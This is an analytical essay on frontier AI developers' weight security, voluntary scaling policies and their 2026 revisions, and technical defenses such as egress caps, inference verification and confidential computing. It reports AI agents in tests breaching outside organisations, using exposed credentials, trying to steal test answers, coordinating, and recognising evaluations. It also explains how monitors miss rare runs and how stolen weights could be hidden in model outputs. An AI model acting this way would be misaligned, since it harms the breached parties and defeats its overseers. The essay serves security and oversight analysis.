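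OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team had seen an agent using the message board about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff investigated the alert and let the test continue. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI took a week to find out after the agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The agents were apparently trying to steal the answers to their test. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* recounts that they carried out about 17,600 actions in two and a half days and used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other services.

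At other companies, the models could reach the internet without breaking out because someone had left access open. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that three of its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, according to CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing*. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that two of the organisations had not noticed. Google's Gemini also entered three companies' systems during a test. Google said the model mistook them for part of the exercise and stopped once it identified them as real, according to Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026).

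These cases are weaker evidence of disloyalty than OpenAI's, because the testers had told the models to hack something. But they are good evidence that monitoring can easily miss rare bad runs, of which there were three in 141,000. If Anthropic had checked a random 0.2 percent of those runs, the rate at which it sampled some of its internal traffic in mid-2026, it would have had about a 0.6 percent chance of checking at least one of the three.

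In some ways a model is easier to guard against than a person. The company can test it in a copy of the real network, cut off its access instantly and record everything it does, whereas an employee has a right to privacy at home. But the usual vetting works poorly on models. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that models increasingly learn when evaluators are testing them, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how a model will behave at work.

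Some of RAND's measures also rely on insiders being human. Requiring two people to approve access to the weights works because two employees are unlikely to be disloyal at the same time. If one copy of a model is disloyal, a second copy probably is too, and OpenAI's agents found a way to coordinate. If a company lets AI agents give approvals, at least one approval should come from a person, or perhaps from a very different model. A hardware limit on outgoing data does not depend on anyone's loyalty, so it works equally well against a person and a model.

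### Discoveries that need protection

An AI model can also produce secrets that are much easier to steal than its weights. By December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had told the US government about cryptographic weaknesses their models had found. *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

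Limits on outgoing data do little to protect a mathematical result, which might fit in ten pages, or about 30,000 characters. Even at the 100 bits per second that Nevo described, it would leak in 40 minutes. An employee who understood the result could also remember it. Protecting it therefore depends on how few people know it, as with the research methods that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied.

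A serious cryptographic weakness could also make model weights easier to steal. Developers encrypt stored weights, authenticate staff cryptographically and rely on digital signatures in confidential computing, so breaking one method could defeat several layers of security. Nobody has published enough about the weaknesses to determine whether they affect any of these systems.

Keeping the findings secret gives everyone else time to replace the vulnerable methods, but only if somebody tells them what to replace. The secret may also not last long, since another company's model could make the same discovery within months. Shafi Goldwasser, a prominent cryptographer, argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, since it protects American communications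 but can use undisclosed weaknesses to intercept foreign ones.

### One company compared with the whole internet

Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more depends on how long a flaw stays open after attackers become able to find it. Suppose defenders get a model five months before attackers have an equally good one, and the defenders use it to find a flaw on the first day. A company that develops and installs a fix within two weeks closes the flaw before attackers get their model. A hospital that needs 18 months to replace the affected equipment is exposed for 13 months after attackers get theirs.

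A well-run AI developer can be much better placed to fix security flaws than the internet at large. It controls its own network, so it can order an update everywhere at once. It can search its own code with a model that nobody outside the company has, remove software it doesn't need, and rewrite critical parts so that engineers can prove them free of certain errors. On the wider internet, the people who find a flaw, fix it and install the patch usually work for different organisations, and some equipment has no one maintaining it.

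However, the developer loses its head start if an attacker steals its newest model, or if a foreign state has one that is just as good. Its advantage is therefore greatest against criminals and smallest against the attackers that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop. The developer also keeps changing its code, which creates new flaws for both sides to find, and it cannot install updates on its suppliers' machines.

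Many of the failures of 2026 were also simpler than this. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) attributes the internet access in Anthropic's tests to a "misunderstanding" with an outside evaluator. Even a developer with the best hacking model needs someone to check that a test network is disconnected and to stop the test when an alert comes in.

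## What developers do when safeguards are late

A developer whose security falls short of what its model requires can pause, restrict who uses the model, narrow the requirement, invoke an escape clause, rewrite its policy, or proceed and disclose the gap. Anthropic has done all of these except invoke an escape clause, and has explained most of its decisions in writing, so most of the evidence comes from Anthropic.

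### Pausing

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei argued that the AI industry needed to slow down and disclosed that his company, Anthropic, had begun to do so. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic moved pre-training, the long first stage of training, from November to January for its next model. The company wanted to use the delay, which would last six weeks or more, for security work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

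Of these measures, only delaying pre-training prevents the theft of a new model, because nobody can steal weights that don't exist yet. It is therefore much closer than the others to what an if-then commitment requires. But it doesn't protect the models Anthropic has already trained, including the unreleased Model 2.

Six weeks is also very short compared with the year RAND allowed for its urgent recommendations alone. Anthropic could finish a few controls in six weeks, but it could not get from SL3 to SL4. An if-then commitment would have allowed the restart only once the security was in place.

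No rule required this pause. In April 2026 Anthropic amended its policy to make clear that it could pause whenever it saw fit, even if the policy did not require it. A company can also end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses. OpenAI had made a similar choice in September when it shelved a model, but its reason was poor alignment results, not late security.

Investors do not seem to have minded Anthropic's six-week delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares jumped on the news, at a time when it faced growing criticism from the AI safety community. The rise is weak evidence against the idea that investors will punish any company that slows down, because share prices move for many reasons and investors might react differently to a two-year delay.

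### Restricting who may use the model

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at hacking. It gave access to selected organisations instead, mainly through Project Glasswing. The RSP did not require this restriction, since it has no threshold for cyberattacks. Even the versions before 3.0 listed cyber operations only as a capability under assessment, according to GovAI.

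A developer gives up much less with a restricted release than with a pause. It loses some sales, but it can still charge the customers it selects and use the model in its own research, so it keeps most of its lead. It may also need fewer safeguards. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, a model for general use had to withstand intensive attempts to defeat its filters, while access controls and monitoring were enough for sufficiently trusted users.

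A restricted release may be enough if the main danger is that customers will misuse the model, but it is a much weaker response to theft. Having fewer customers may mean fewer servers and connections to defend, but a foreign intelligence service doesn't need an account to steal the model. The restriction on Mythos Preview also failed to stop contractors from using the model without permission that same month.

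### Narrowing the requirement

A developer can also meet a security requirement on time by narrowing it. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the scope of its ASL-3 security standard, and later that month put ASL-3 into force.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog, reproduced in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). For biological weapons, the company was worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely through a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any question, than through theft. Relatively few employees could steal the model, so Anthropic did not think they changed the risk much. For automated AI research, it was worried about a model carrying out sabotage inside the company, which does not require theft.

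The number of people who could steal a model's weights is a poor measure of the harm, because a single employee could publish them and give large numbers of people a model without safeguards. Anthropic could never recall the weights after that. Jailbreaks also spread easily, and using one takes no special hardware, but Anthropic could fix a jailbreak within days.

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on the policy, recalls that people disagreed about what ASL-3 security was for. Some believed it should prevent even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing the weights. Karnofsky considers that goal unrealistic in the time the company had. Others did not expect it to stop such insiders, and he thinks Anthropic would probably have met this lower standard even without its limits on outgoing data. His account lends some support to AI Lab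 Watch's suspicion that Anthropic narrowed the standard because it could not meet the original one, though the reasons in the changelog may also have been sincere.

Developers can also narrow a requirement by raising the threshold that triggers it. Until February 2026, Anthropic had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing the wrong goals. On 10 February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, based on a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

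Anthropic gave up less than the timing suggests. It had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for its strongest new models whether or not they crossed the threshold, and it published the Opus 4.6 report on the same day as its conclusion.

On 8 July Anthropic revised the remaining threshold again. It will not count the threshold as crossed if overall progress is constant or slowing, even if progress is dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools. For example, if the pace of progress would have halved without AI tools, and the tools doubled it back to the old speed, the threshold would remain uncrossed. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend may continue without speeding up.

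That makes sense as a definition of runaway self-improvement, but it is a strange basis for deciding how well to guard the weights. A rival that stole the model in this example would get a tool that doubles the pace of research, whether or not Anthropic's own progress was speeding up overall.

Zvi expects companies to change or ignore a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to respond to an obviously risky model that has not technically crossed one. He would still prefer that they honour thresholds even when they think a crossing should not count. His worry applies even when each revision is reasonable, because the company that pays for the safeguards also decides which crossings are harmless.

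### Escape clauses

An *escape clause* lets a developer relax its safeguards if rivals go ahead without comparable ones. METR suggested including one when it introduced the idea of these policies in 2023, because it feared that cautious developers would slow down while reckless ones rushed ahead.

METR set demanding conditions for using the clause. The developer had to believe that rivals' continued progress posed an unacceptably high risk, and it had to have exhausted the alternatives, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It then had to tell its employees, its board and government authorities that it was using the clause and that its own development was no longer safe. It also had to say that AI systems, including its own, posed an immediate risk of catastrophe, and work with governments on limits that would bind every developer.

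The companies' own clauses require less. GovAI quotes the two that Anthropic used before 2026. The first, from 2023, applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when "a clearly bad actor" was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. The 2024 clause applied when another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It could therefore apply during ordinary competition, since the other developer did not have to be malicious or close to causing a catastrophe.

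OpenAI and Google DeepMind put similar provisions in the 2025 versions of their policies. OpenAI promises that if it lowers its safeguards, it will keep them "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". DeepMind writes that its adoption of the measures in its policy "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

| Clause | When the developer may relax its safeguards | What it must do |
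|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal, 2023 | Rivals pose an unacceptable risk and the alternatives have failed | Tell staff, board and governments that its development is no longer safe, and seek immediate limits on everyone |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Extreme emergency involving a reckless bad actor | Consult governments and make its case publicly as far as possible |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Invest significantly in making the case for US regulation |
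| OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that a rival has built or released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Acknowledge the change publicly, avoid meaningfully raising overall risk and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar measures | Nothing specific |

OpenAI's clause is the strictest company clause now in use, but it still allows standards to fall a long way. A developer can relax its safeguards until they are slightly better than the weakest rival's, then relax them further if that rival does the same. Each step may be too small to raise overall risk meaningfully, but together the steps could raise it a lot.

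The clauses rely on *marginal risk*, the risk that a developer's model adds to what other developers' models already pose. Suppose each of five developers adds two percentage points to the annual chance of a catastrophe, for a total of ten. Each can truthfully say that if it alone stopped, eight points would remain, but if all five reason this way, all ten remain. This argument is especially easy to make about weight security, because a spy agency can steal from the least secure company instead.

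No developer appears to have publicly invoked an escape clause, perhaps partly because it is hard to show that the conditions hold. OpenAI, for example, would have to rigorously confirm what a competitor has built and how the competitor protects it, and competitors keep both secret.

METR's version has a different problem. Karnofsky now thinks it relied too heavily on tests to reveal danger clearly. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a strong case that the risk from biological weapons was low. Nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and studies of this kind take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. A developer in this position cannot honestly announce an immediate risk of catastrophe,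 so it cannot meet METR's conditions.

### Rewriting the policy

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its whole policy with version 3.0, which dropped the implied promise to pause and made SL4 a recommendation for the industry. It could have kept the old policy, which still included the 2024 escape clause, until it needed to use that clause.

Anthropic gave three reasons. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could easily meet the higher requirements alone. Anthropic considered defining its higher security levels so that they would be easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat their purpose.

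GovAI points out that Anthropic's stronger safeguards had always depended on its rivals, because the escape clause let Anthropic lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. Under the rewritten policy, Anthropic starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. This change matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing, which is nearly always the case. A company that is unsure about its rivals no longer has to have the stronger safeguards.

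Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in his case for it that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the later thresholds within two years. Most people took the old policy to mean that Anthropic would then have to protect its weights against state-backed thieves. The only plausible ways Karnofsky saw to do that in time were to pause development, possibly for years, or to give security such priority that the effect would be much the same, for example by offering Anthropic's models only in very limited settings.

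He thinks that slowing down this much might be right if everyone did it, but he doesn't expect that. He also rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would rather stop together than race, because he believes that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. He doubts that a pause would alert people to the danger. As long as the evidence of danger remains ambiguous, he expects other people to think that Anthropic is deluded and rivals to find it easier to raise money and recruit staff.

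Karnofsky also argues that the unreachable requirement was already doing harm. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the later thresholds, the policy would require a very costly pause with little obvious benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments as a result, but he did not want its risk assessments to depend on people resisting that pressure.

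The requirement also did not make the security arrive sooner. Karnofsky says work towards ASL-3 had been urgent and focused because the goal seemed achievable. For the next level, staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline was far away. He compares this to running five kilometres, where trying to beat your own record makes you faster than trying to beat the world record. He also wonders whether the focus on protecting model weights had distracted Anthropic from duller work that would have made the whole company more secure.

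This is a strong argument against keeping the old requirement in 2026, but it is less convincing as a defence of how Anthropic reached that point. The company published its first policy in September 2023. If RAND's guess of about five years is right, a serious effort that began then might have produced state-proof security by late 2028, not long after Karnofsky's two years run out. But Anthropic had left the later security levels largely undefined, planning to fill them in once it knew more about the models. The requirement was out of reach partly because nobody could start building to a standard the company had not yet set.

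GovAI's researchers disliked the rewrite at first but came to agree with much of it. They thought Anthropic had three choices. It could keep its promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and later use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer something in return. They considered the last option the best because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company wouldn't follow.

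They still worried that Anthropic would now be more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps government intervention, while a report that admits a high risk and justifies going ahead will attract much less attention. They also blamed Anthropic for letting people think the promise was binding, and feared that other companies would weaken their own policies without offering anything in return.

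In return, Anthropic offered mainly information. It promised a public roadmap of safety goals, including some ambitious security projects, and regular Risk Reports that cover its unreleased models as well as its products. GovAI welcomed both but noted that Anthropic sets the goals, assesses its own progress and decides what to redact.

GovAI also thought that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing or spending for the goals in its roadmap. Karnofsky objects to promises that a company may be unable to keep, but that objection is hard to apply here, because any company can keep a promise to spend a certain share of its budget on security. Such a promise would also help the company start early enough, which matters most in the timing model.

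### What Anthropic still promises if its rivals behave

Anthropic kept a limited form of the old commitment in Appendix A of the new policy. The appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations, two of which concern "highly capable" models, meaning models past the threshold for automated AI research.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the timing model, this commits Anthropic to using its lead time for security, but never to falling behind.

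If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall safeguards and delay until it has done so. Under the third commitment, if any competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay anything.

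Neither promise to delay covers the situation that Painter described, in which a rival is close behind and has weak or unknown safeguards. This is also the most likely situation, judging by the main developers' small leads and secrecy about security in 2026. Karnofsky expects Appendix A to have little effect, good or bad, because companies have great difficulty finding out how their competitors manage risk. Its main value may come later, if developers find a way to prove their security to one another, because Anthropic will already have promised to keep up with them.

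If Anthropic believes that the risk from the industry's models is high, and it justifies going ahead partly on the grounds of marginal risk, its Risk Report must also cover how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it sees in continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Normally the chief executive and one other officer decide, but if the marginal-risk argument plays a major role, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The Trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and helps to choose the board.

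This keeps some of what METR wanted from an escape clause, since Anthropic has to publish its reasoning and describe its efforts to get everyone regulated. But the company no longer has to say that its development is unsafe, only to acknowledge when it thinks its models pose significant risks.

Anthropic amended the policy four more times between April and July 2026, ending with version 3.4, which it still listed as current on 2 December. More changes are likely, because the company plans to publish a framework on the pace of AI development by mid-January, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

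### Going on and disclosing the gap

The August 2026 Risk Report was the first big test of the new approach. Anthropic had to justify in it continuing with the models it had on 15 July, and did so mainly by arguing that the risk was low rather than by pointing to its competitors.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues separately about each kind of risk. Its argument about the danger that a model might secretly work against the company rests on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they would struggle to carry out harmful plans unnoticed. Anthropic lists the possibility that it has underestimated these capabilities as one limitation of the argument.

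Webull reports that Anthropic was acting as though its models had crossed the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. The ASL-3 protections that its policy calls for at that threshold were already in force, except for the filters it had mistakenly left off for contractors.

Anthropic did not have the security it recommends for automated AI research, which is roughly SL4. It rated the risk "low", though rud.is notes that it did so with less conviction than before. Its main reason for saying the models had not crossed the threshold was that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. The decision to proceed therefore depended on the models being below the threshold, where SL4 was not yet needed, and not on Anthropic's security.

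METR checked this part of the report with access to confidential data. It agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's private figures to calculate a 1.97-fold speedup in progress. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July.

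Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from a threshold of 2. A requirement for security that takes years to build should not depend on such a small difference, which is a good reason for developers to start preparing well before they reach the threshold.

Anthropic changed its position within three months. In a share prospectus filed on 26 October, it wrote that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. A week later it added that it might meet the threshold "imminently". On 10 November it wrote that it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". Zinner points out that, the day before, the company had published its judgment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true because the policy lets Anthropic count a doubling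 that it expects but has not yet observed.

One developer, which the December reviews placed no higher than SL3, has declared a threshold met without having the security it recommends for that threshold. No other developer appears to have made such a declaration. OpenAI came close in August, when it could not rule out that its Astra model had critical cyber capabilities, but it did not declare that the model had them.

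Anthropic did not break its policy, because SL4 had been only a recommendation since February. Under the old policy, as most people understood it, a declaration like this would have required protection against state-backed thieves, and without it the company would have had to pause or use its escape clause. Anthropic removed the requirement less than nine months before it would probably have applied.

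This gives some support to both Karnofsky and GovAI. Karnofsky predicted that a company would assess its models more honestly if an unwelcome result did not force it to stop, and Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of a forecast, when it could have waited for firmer data. GovAI feared that admitting a high level of capability would have few consequences, and the declaration did not oblige Anthropic to improve its weight security to any particular level. The delay to pre-training followed within weeks, but it was voluntary.

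Painter wanted companies to say publicly when they no longer manage the risk adequately, and the way Anthropic made its declaration also falls short of that. Anthropic put it in a prospectus for investors, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A prospectus has the advantage that a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors in it, but few people outside finance read one. Anthropic wrote only that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. It did not say which future models it had in mind or how much faster it expected progress to become.

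Amodei's essay reached many more people, and by calling for legislation it did part of what Painter hoped such admissions would do. But its tone differs from the one Painter had in mind. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

Anthropic will have to be more specific in its next Risk Report, which is due by mid-February 2027 because its policy requires one at least every six months. Anthropic must discuss in the report whether it has crossed the thresholds in its industry recommendations and, where relevant, whether it meets the matching standards. If the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and leaves out information outsiders need to judge the risk, at least one independent reviewer must see a nearly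 complete version and publish an assessment.

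## Technical research that could shorten the gap

When Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, it did not have SL4, the security level it recommends for that threshold. Some of what SL4 and SL5 require is ordinary work that any company could start now, but other parts exist only as prototypes, draft standards or experiments on small models. Faster research on those parts would shorten the build time in the timing model.

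### Limits on outgoing data

Egress controls limit how fast data can leave a network, which makes model weights harder to steal because the files are so large. Anthropic introduced "preliminary" limits in May 2025, among more than 100 security controls under ASL-3. Its systems can block traffic that uses an unusual amount of bandwidth. The company eventually wants the limits to be so low that even an attacker who had compromised much of its network would struggle to get the weights out before someone noticed. To set the limits, Anthropic had to work out how data leaves its systems, which helped it detect and respond to attacks in general.

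Stealing a 1-terabyte model (8 trillion bits) over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 13 minutes, which is probably too fast for anyone to react. At 1 megabit per second, it takes about 93 days, or about 23 days if the thief first compresses the file to a quarter of its size, as developers sometimes do to run models more cheaply.

A thief can compress a model more than a developer would, because the file doesn't have to work until the thief has restored it. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, shrank a small open model about 16-fold and then repaired it with extra training on about 0.01 percent as much data as the original training. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 percent. A model nearly five times as large, which got much less repair training, fell from 70.5 to 61.2 percent at about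 sevenfold compression. The paper also suggests that a model with 70 billion parameters might survive 160-fold compression, but there the researchers measured only how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, not what the model could still do.

How useful the delay is depends on how likely the developer is to notice the theft. Brown and colleagues assume that the chance of detection is the same each day. The table is based on that assumption and a limit of 1 megabit per second.

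| File to move | Time needed | Chance of finishing undetected at 1% detection per day | At 10% per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte, uncompressed | 93 days | 39% | Under 0.01% |
| Compressed 4-fold | 23 days | 79% | 9% |
| Compressed 16-fold | 6 days | 94% | 54% |

If a careful attacker has a 0.1 percent chance of being detected each day, as Brown and colleagues assume, even the 93-day theft would succeed 91 percent of the time. Without good monitoring, a limit of this size only delays the theft.

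A much lower limit on outgoing data could work even if nobody noticed the theft. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from the Security Level 5 Task Force, takes this approach. It proposes keeping the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated networks in which hardware rather than software caps the outgoing data rate. At a cap of about 3,200 bits per second, stealing a terabyte of weights compressed 16-fold would take five years. That rate is enough for 32 researchers at the 100 bits per second each that Nevo described, but far too low for a public service.

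The cap would also apply between a developer's own sites. Each enclave has to fit in one building, and anything larger than the cap allows has to travel on encrypted disks. Developers that train one model across several data centres might have to stop or find a very different method. Thiergart and colleagues list this among their open questions.

Brown and colleagues also tried changing the weights. Extra training to make the weights harder to compress helped by only 3 to 10 percent. They then tested a scheme that regularly rearranges the weights so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. An attacker could undo this for a single layer, but rebuilding the whole model proved much harder. The most promising idea was a hidden watermark that records where and when a copy was in use. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and it survived further training, but the researchers did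 not test it against someone trying to remove it. A watermark can help the owner trace a leak, but only after the model has been stolen.

### When the service sends a terabyte a day

A public service that sends its customers a terabyte of text a day would average 93 megabits per second. Under a limit of 1 megabit per second, it would need 93 days to deliver one day's answers. A total cap high enough for all the legitimate traffic would let an attacker who controls the server hide stolen data among the answers and take the whole model out in a day.

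Images, speech and video make the problem much worse. Brown and colleagues estimate that a user who receives ten pages of text a day gets about 240,000 bits. Adding an image and half an hour of speech multiplies this by about a thousand, and adding half an hour of video multiplies it by almost 40,000. A developer can reduce the problem by keeping the language model on servers that send out only text and generating the other media elsewhere.

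The secured server can also compress the text it sends. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) does this with language models, which are good at predicting text, because predictable text takes few bits to store. The server could send a short code, and a weaker model outside the secure area could turn it back into text. Asking the strong model for a concise rewrite first reduced the text to about 3 percent of its original size. The limit for the imaginary service could then fall from a terabyte to 30 gigabytes a day. At that rate, stealing a terabyte of uncompressed weights would take 33 days, but a thief who had compressed them 16-fold would need only two days.

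Their most extreme method resembles the game Twenty Questions. A small model attempts a problem and asks a large one ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, so only ten bits have to leave the secure server. Of the problems that the small model had failed but a stronger model could solve, it then solved 23 to 72 percent on easier benchmarks and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones.

Most of that improvement came from giving the small model another try. It did nearly as well when it answered its own questions as when the large model answered them, and it did better on two of the eight benchmarks. The large model's answers added at most about nine percentage points. The 72 percent figure is based on only 12 problems, and the small model could solve 67 percent of them without help. Ten bits are far too few for a service that customers would pay for, but less extreme compression looks useful now.

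### Checking that the answers came from the model

A developer can also check whether the answers contain anything the model did not produce, using the method in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025).

A language model generates text one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the server picks one using random numbers. If those numbers come from a recorded starting value, called a seed, another computer with the same model, prompt and seed can repeat the choice. An attacker who hides data in the text must sometimes pick different tokens, which the second computer can detect.

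In the proposed system, a gateway records each prompt, answer and seed. A separate, trusted server re-runs a random sample and compares the results, and the security team investigates large differences. The trusted server already has the full answer, so it can check every token in one pass, which uses the hardware several times as efficiently as generating the answer did. It also needs to check only a small sample. If a service sends a terabyte a day in 2-kilobyte messages and 1 percent of them carry stolen data, a random check of one message in 5,000 will include about 1,000 of those messages each day.

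Even honest servers don't always produce matching outputs, because AI chips may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next. This changes the rounding slightly, which can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. If the checker would accept any of *A* tokens at some point in the text, an attacker can convey at most log₂ *A* bits there, which is zero for one acceptable token and one bit for two. In the experiments, more than one token was acceptable at about 2 percent of positions. With two acceptable choices at each of those positions, the average capacity is 0.02 bits per token, compared with about 17 for an attacker free to choose any token from a vocabulary of 100,000.

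On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, the scheme reduced the information an attacker could send unnoticed to less than 0.5 percent of the traffic. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. This bound assumes the attacker is as skilled as possible, so a real attacker would probably take longer. However, compressing the weights 16-fold would cut the 200 days to about 13.

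The 200-day figure also applies only to an attacker who wants to stay hidden. An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed could fill every answer with stolen data and finish in a day, or in 90 minutes if the file were compressed 16-fold. Verification helps against this attacker only if it triggers an alarm and someone disconnects the server in time. It works best together with a limit on traffic, which slows open theft.

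Rinberg and Karvonen's team also assume that the trusted server and the logs are secure, that an attacker can't predict which answers the server will check, and that data has no other way out. Meeting each assumption would take separate security work. The team tested ordinary text generation on models of up to 30 billion parameters. The checks would also have to account for a faster method that many commercial services use, in which a small model drafts the text and a large one corrects it.

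They left open how to combine the evidence from many answers. This matters in practice because an alarm that goes off for any single odd token will eventually go off on honest traffic. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found that a simple version of the earlier rule raised false alarms on nearly every honest stream of 250 answers and missed an attacker who didn't know the seed.

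Their replacement works like a series of bets against the server's honesty. The monitor starts with a score of 1, multiplies it after each answer, and raises an alarm if it reaches 200. Suppose at most 10 percent of honest answers contain a suspicious mismatch. At the largest bet the method allows, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5 and an ordinary one halves it. If the server is honest, the average multiplier is at most 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score doesn't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. Even with another 0.5 percent added for errors in estimating the honest rate, the chance of any false alarm stays below 1 percent. If a dishonest server produces suspicious mismatches often, the score quickly passes 200.

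In tests on four models, this monitor raised no false alarms. It caught every attack by someone who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who did know the seed could make the changes look like rounding errors, but only by sending much less information. The monitor caught the faster versions of this attack on two of the models, but on the other two it caught almost none within 250 answers. Those two had noisier calculations, which made the changes easier to hide.

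The highest rate that went unnoticed on either of them was below 0.05 bits per token. At that rate, a service that outputs a terabyte of text a day, or roughly 250 billion tokens, would leak up to 1.5 gigabytes a day. Stealing a full terabyte would take nearly two years, or about six weeks if the file were compressed 16-fold. A longer test might have caught the attack, since the monitor keeps accumulating evidence. But even at these rates, an attacker could easily steal something small, such as a password.

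An October 2026 update to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that the company is running a prototype of this idea on its production traffic. The prototype checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights, which would also reveal an intruder who had secretly modified the model. As part of this work, Anthropic began digitally signing all the token traffic inside its systems, and the signatures have already exposed one rare, harmless fault. The company has not published how small a leak the prototype can detect.

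### Confidential computing

Unlike egress limits and verification, confidential computing is meant to stop an attacker from reading the weights in the first place. A developer can encrypt weights on a disk, but an ordinary server must decrypt them to run the model, and someone who controls the server's operating system can then copy them from memory.

A chip with confidential computing calculates a digital fingerprint of the software it is about to run and signs that fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The owner of the weights checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of approved programs, a procedure called attestation. If both checks pass, the owner's system releases the decryption key for the weights, and the machine decrypts them in protected memory that other software can't read. If an intruder alters the software, the fingerprint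 changes and the owner's system doesn't release the key.

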